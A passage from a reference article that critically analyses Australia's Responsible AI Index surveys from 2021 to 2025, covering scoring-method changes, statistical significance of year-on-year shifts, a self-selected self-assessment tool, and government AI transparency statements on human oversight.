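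Some of these organisations may handle challenges informally, for example through a general complaints line. Others may have a formal process that the respondent forgot to report. The adoption rates could therefore be too low, as well as the agreement too high. But forgotten processes probably don't explain the whole gap between 36% and 80%. More likely, many people agree with a flattering statement about their employer without having a specific process in mind.

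The gap also appears in every edition that reports one, and in all 66 pairings tried above. Confidence seems to depend on who answers, however. Users of the self-assessment tool rated their capability at 5.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 in the 2025 survey, even though the two groups' Index scores were almost identical. The gap might therefore be smaller in a different sample.

### What government agencies put in writing

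*AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026), a study for the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), looked at documents instead of asking managers. It concerns a rule requiring most federal departments and agencies to publish an AI transparency statement by February 2025. The statement must explain how the agency uses AI, including any use that could significantly affect the public without human review.

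Weatherall and colleagues collected 110 statements, some of them voluntary. Of these, 33 (30%) either did not address human oversight or gave only the government's standard wording. Fourteen did not address it, including seven from bodies that use AI, and 19 repeated or paraphrased the standard wording. The Treasury, for example, wrote that it does not use AI in ways that the public may interact with directly or be significantly affected by "without human intervention". The researchers point out that this could mean that the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, that the effects are minor, or that a person steps in.

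In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) found much the same in 101 statements they gathered in November 2025. Of these, 92% mentioned some way of monitoring AI. Statements that promised human oversight generally didn't explain details such as how staff review AI outputs or how often they intervene.

These studies only partly support the Index's finding. They cover only federal bodies, which make up at most a small part of the Index sample, and neither measured confidence. An agency may also have good oversight but describe it badly. The studies do show that organisations find it easier to claim human oversight than to describe it, even when they have to account for it in public.

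Weatherall and colleagues also disagreed with the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which oversees the rule, about compliance. They could not find statements for 30 bodies that the rule might cover, although ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) notes that the DTA considers these bodies out of scope. The DTA had given the researchers a list of 92 bodies that it regarded as bound by the rule and, as they understood it, fully compliant. The list included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which ceased operations in 2014 and for which they could find neither a statement nor a website. In March 2026, the DTA (2026) announced a central public register of the statements, as the researchers had recommended, and reported that all 94 agencies subject to the rule had met their publishing obligations. That total measures only publication,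 so it can include agencies whose statements leave out human oversight.

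## What can be compared between 2021 and 2025

The mean Index score fell from 62 in the 2022 edition to 44 in the 2024 edition. Fifth Quadrant changed its scoring method between those editions, so the 2021 results are best compared only with those from 2022, and the 2024 results only with those from 2025.

| Edition | Fieldwork | Respondents | What the score is made of | Mean | Top segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
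| 2021 | 2021 | 416 | self-ratings (75%) and a count of actions (25%) | 62 | Maturing (80 or more): 8% |
| 2022 | 24 October to 9 November 2022 | 439 | same as 2021 | 62 | Maturing (80 or more): 3% |
| 2024 | 11 March to 22 April 2024 | 413 | 38 practices, in place or planned | 44 | Leading (70 or more): 8% |
| 2025 | 2 April to 5 May 2025 | 418 | 45 practices, in place or planned | 43 | Leading (70 or more): 12% |

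The second edition has 2022 in its title but came out in 2023, so some documents call it the 2023 Index. One is *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023), a briefing from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources to the industry minister. It is dated 17 March and gives early April as the expected launch date. Fifth Quadrant's own announcement, *2022 Responsible AI Index* (2023), is dated 4 May.

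### The first method

In the first two editions, three quarters of the score came from respondents rating their own organisation's performance from 0 to 10 on 16 statements, such as having a leadership team that is "clearly accountable for the impact of AI systems". The other quarter came from how many of 13 actions the organisation had taken, such as reviewing algorithms for bias or getting legal advice on liability. Fifth Quadrant included this count to correct for respondents who rated themselves too highly.

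The 13 actions counted for only a quarter of the score, so high self-ratings could largely make up for taking none of them. If each action earned an equal share of the 25 points, an organisation that had taken none but rated itself 8 out of 10 on every statement would score 60, just below the mean. One that had taken all 13 but rated itself 5 on every statement would score 62.5.

All 13 actions were less common in 2022 than in 2021, and their average rate fell from 29% to 23%, but the mean score rose slightly, from 61.6 to 62.1. By this reference's calculation, the fall in actions should have lowered the mean by about 1.5 points (25 × 0.058), so higher self-ratings must have added about two points. Self-ratings supplied roughly 56 of the 62 points in 2022. A score based only on the actions would have fallen from 29 to 23.

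Catriona Wallace, who conceived the Index, called the results "disappointingly flat" in Fifth Quadrant's announcement. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources told the minister that there had been "little change" in overall performance, and its summary didn't mention the fall in reported actions. The department also planned to use the Index "as a measure of success" for its AI policies, but the overall score could stay level while organisations reported doing less.

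The top segment shrank from 33 of 416 organisations to 15 of 439. An organisation needed at least three actions to reach 80 points, even with perfect self-ratings, so the segment was more sensitive to the fall than the mean was.

### Why the drop from 62 to 44 is not a decline

The 2024 edition dropped the self-ratings and scored only practices, with half marks for planned ones. This measures what organisations do better, but the scores are on a different scale from earlier editions. Fifth Quadrant warned in the 2024 report that most of the data "cannot be tracked to previous years".

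The sample and segments changed too. In 2022, 11% of respondents came from organisations that only intended to introduce AI within 12 months, and later editions excluded such organisations. "Developing" meant a score of 65–79 under the old method and means 25–49 under the new one. The top segment now starts at 70 instead of 80, so its growth from 3% to 8% between 2022 and 2024 is no more meaningful than the fall in the mean.

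Steve Nuttall, a director of Fifth Quadrant, said in iTnews' *CEOs play a pivotal role in an effective responsible AI strategy* that he wanted to see "a significant shift from Initiating to Maturing" within one to two years, and that it would be bad if this didn't happen. The new method also made it impossible to check whether it did, because the next edition had neither segment.

Seven individual practices can be roughly compared across the break because they appear in all four editions with the same or nearly the same wording. The averages are this reference's calculations.

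| Practice in place | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Materials explaining AI inputs and decisions | 27% | 26% | 39% | 42% |
| Legal advice on potential liability | 25% | 23% | 35% | 34% |
| Monitoring outcomes for customers or employees | 30% | 25% | 25% | 32% |
| Reviewing global best practice | 30% | 24% | 24% | 27% |
| Engaging business leaders on responsible AI | 28% | 23% | 25% | 28% |
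| Assessing risks and opportunities for human rights | 29% | 22% | 22% | 25% |
| Hiring a more diverse workforce | 24% | 18% | 28% | 26% |
| Average | 28% | 23% | 28% | 31% |

None of the seven fell between 2022 and 2024, when the mean score dropped by 18 points. The average in 2025 was only three points higher than in 2021, which suggests little sign of a collapse or rapid progress.

The rise after 2022 may partly reflect changes in the surveys. The earlier surveys put these actions in one long list, while the later ones asked about each dimension separately, and people may tick more actions when the lists are shorter. Excluding organisations that had not started to introduce AI would also raise the rates.

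Comparisons by size are even less reliable. Organisations with 20–99 employees had the lowest mean in 2021 (58.0), the highest in 2022 (64.0) and the lowest in 2025 (40). The rise from last to first happened without any change of method. The new method could explain the later fall if managers of small firms rate themselves generously but have fewer formal practices. However, the year-on-year changes in the 2025 report suggest that the group scored 42 in 2024, ahead of organisations with 100–249 employees at 39.

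### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The 2024 and 2025 editions use the same scoring rule and similar samples. They differ mainly in the list of practices, which grew from 38 to 45, with one or two added in each dimension.

The one-point fall in the mean is too small to interpret. Judging by the segment means, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points. Two random samples of this size could easily differ by up to 2.7 points by chance (this reference's estimate: 1.96 × 20 × √(1/413 + 1/418)).

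Comparing the 38 older practices one by one removes the effect of the longer list. Between 2024 and 2025, 16 became more common, 16 became less common and six stayed the same, though one of the six, using software tools for responsible AI, was worded slightly differently in the two years. The average adoption rate rose from 31.5% to 31.9%. Under the 2024 scoring, practices in place would have contributed 33.0 points in 2025, compared with 32.8 the year before. The small fall in the mean score therefore probably comes from the points for planned practices.

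Most changes in single practices are also within the range of chance, which is about six points either way for a practice near 30%:

- Documentation of AI development stayed at 49%.
- Required training for developers and deployers fell from 29% to 24%.
- AI risk committees rose from 26% to 33%.
- Monitoring outcomes for customers or employees rose from 25% to 32%.
- Use of tools to reduce bias rose from 28% to 39%.

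The last three exceed the six-point margin, but about two of the 38 comparisons would do so by chance. Only the 11-point rise in bias tools is too large to dismiss easily as chance.

### Whether more organisations are Leading

The growth of the Leading segment attracted more attention than the mean, and HCAMag put it in its headline. The segment grew from 33 of 413 organisations (8.0%) to 50 of 418 (12.0%). A two-proportion test shows how surprising this would be if the true share had not changed. This reference's calculation uses the combined share of 10.0%:

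z = (0.120 − 0.080) ÷ √(0.100 × 0.900 × (1/413 + 1/418)) ≈ 1.9

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that if nothing had changed, random samples would still differ by at least this much about 6% of the time. The result is suggestive but narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, and the panel samples are not random. The same test gives stronger evidence for the top segment's earlier fall, from 2021 to 2022 (z ≈ 2.9).

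The Implementing segment shrank at the same time, from 115 organisations to 97. The share scoring 50 or more therefore barely changed, from 36% in 2024 (148 of 413) to 35% in 2025 (147 of 418). If there was a real change, it was among organisations already in the upper part of the scale.

The 2025 report also gives higher practice counts for three of the four segments, but given the longer list of practices, these increases do not look like progress. The percentages below are this reference's calculations and use the midpoint where Fifth Quadrant gives a range.

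| Segment | Practices in place, 2024 | Share of 38 | Practices in place, 2025 | Share of 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | 4–5 | 12% | 4–5 | 10% |
| Developing | 9–10 | 25% | 11–12 | 26% |
| Implementing | 16 | 42% | 18–19 | 41% |
| Leading | 28 | 74% | 32–33 | 72% |

The shares could hardly have moved much anyway, because the score that defines each segment depends mainly on the share of practices in place.

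### Industry rankings

Retail and hospitality had the lowest mean score of the eight industry groups in 2024 (38) and tied for the highest in 2025 (47). Professional services fell from first (48) to second last (41). The 2025 report describes customer-facing and technology-driven industries as leading, but the 2024 retail result would have supported the opposite conclusion about customer-facing businesses.

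Each of these groups had about 50 respondents. With a standard deviation of 20, the difference between two random samples of that size has a margin of error of about eight points. Retail's nine-point rise just exceeds that, but with eight industries to compare, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one would move that far by luck. Groups at the top and bottom of a noisy ranking also tend to move back towards the middle in the next survey. Retailers may have made unusual progress, but the survey is too small to show it.

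### The self-assessment tool

The 2025 edition was still the latest in September 2026, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2025* page, but the newest figures come from the self-assessment tool. The 2021 edition also came with a self-assessment tool, according to Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*.

The new tool's mean of 44, from nearly 250 organisations, does not support the survey's 43 as a national figure, although Fifth Quadrant argues that it does. The tool's users did not resemble the survey's respondents in other ways, and they were not a better sample of Australian organisations.

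Users chose to take part, and any organisation could, including those too small for the survey. People may use such a tool because they are just starting and want guidance, or because they have done a lot and want to see a good score. That would explain why users' scores are more spread out, with only 48% in the two middle segments compared with 71% of survey respondents. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The means match because the extra low and high scores roughly cancel out.

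The two groups also report different practices:

| Practice in place | Tool users | 2025 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging business leaders on responsible AI | 53% | 28% |
| Monitoring industry standards | 47% | 32% |
| Reviewing global best practice | 46% | 27% |
| AI risk or governance committee | 45% | 33% |
| Tools to reduce bias | 36% | 39% |
| Reviewing training data and algorithms for bias | 32% | 41% |
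| Recourse for members of the public harmed by AI | 21% | 30% |
| Oversight measures for self-learning or autonomous systems | 17% | 23% |

Fifth Quadrant concludes from the tool's results that "commitment is running ahead of control", meaning that organisations have leadership support and committees but lack safeguards for live systems. The survey doesn't show this pattern, since slightly more of its respondents have recourse mechanisms (30%) than engage business leaders (28%). In the 2025 report, Fifth Quadrant concluded nearly the opposite, that many organisations can explain their AI but lack governance structures.

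Tool users also rated their own ability lower than survey respondents rated theirs (5.9 out of 10 against 7.4). Fifth Quadrant takes the 5.9 as a sign that tool users are "not overstating their progress", whereas its main finding about survey respondents was that they were overconfident. The questions were different, since one was about using AI responsibly and the other about building a responsible system. People who seek out an assessment may also be more aware of their weaknesses. But if tool users were representative of the country, the survey's central finding about confidence would be in doubt.
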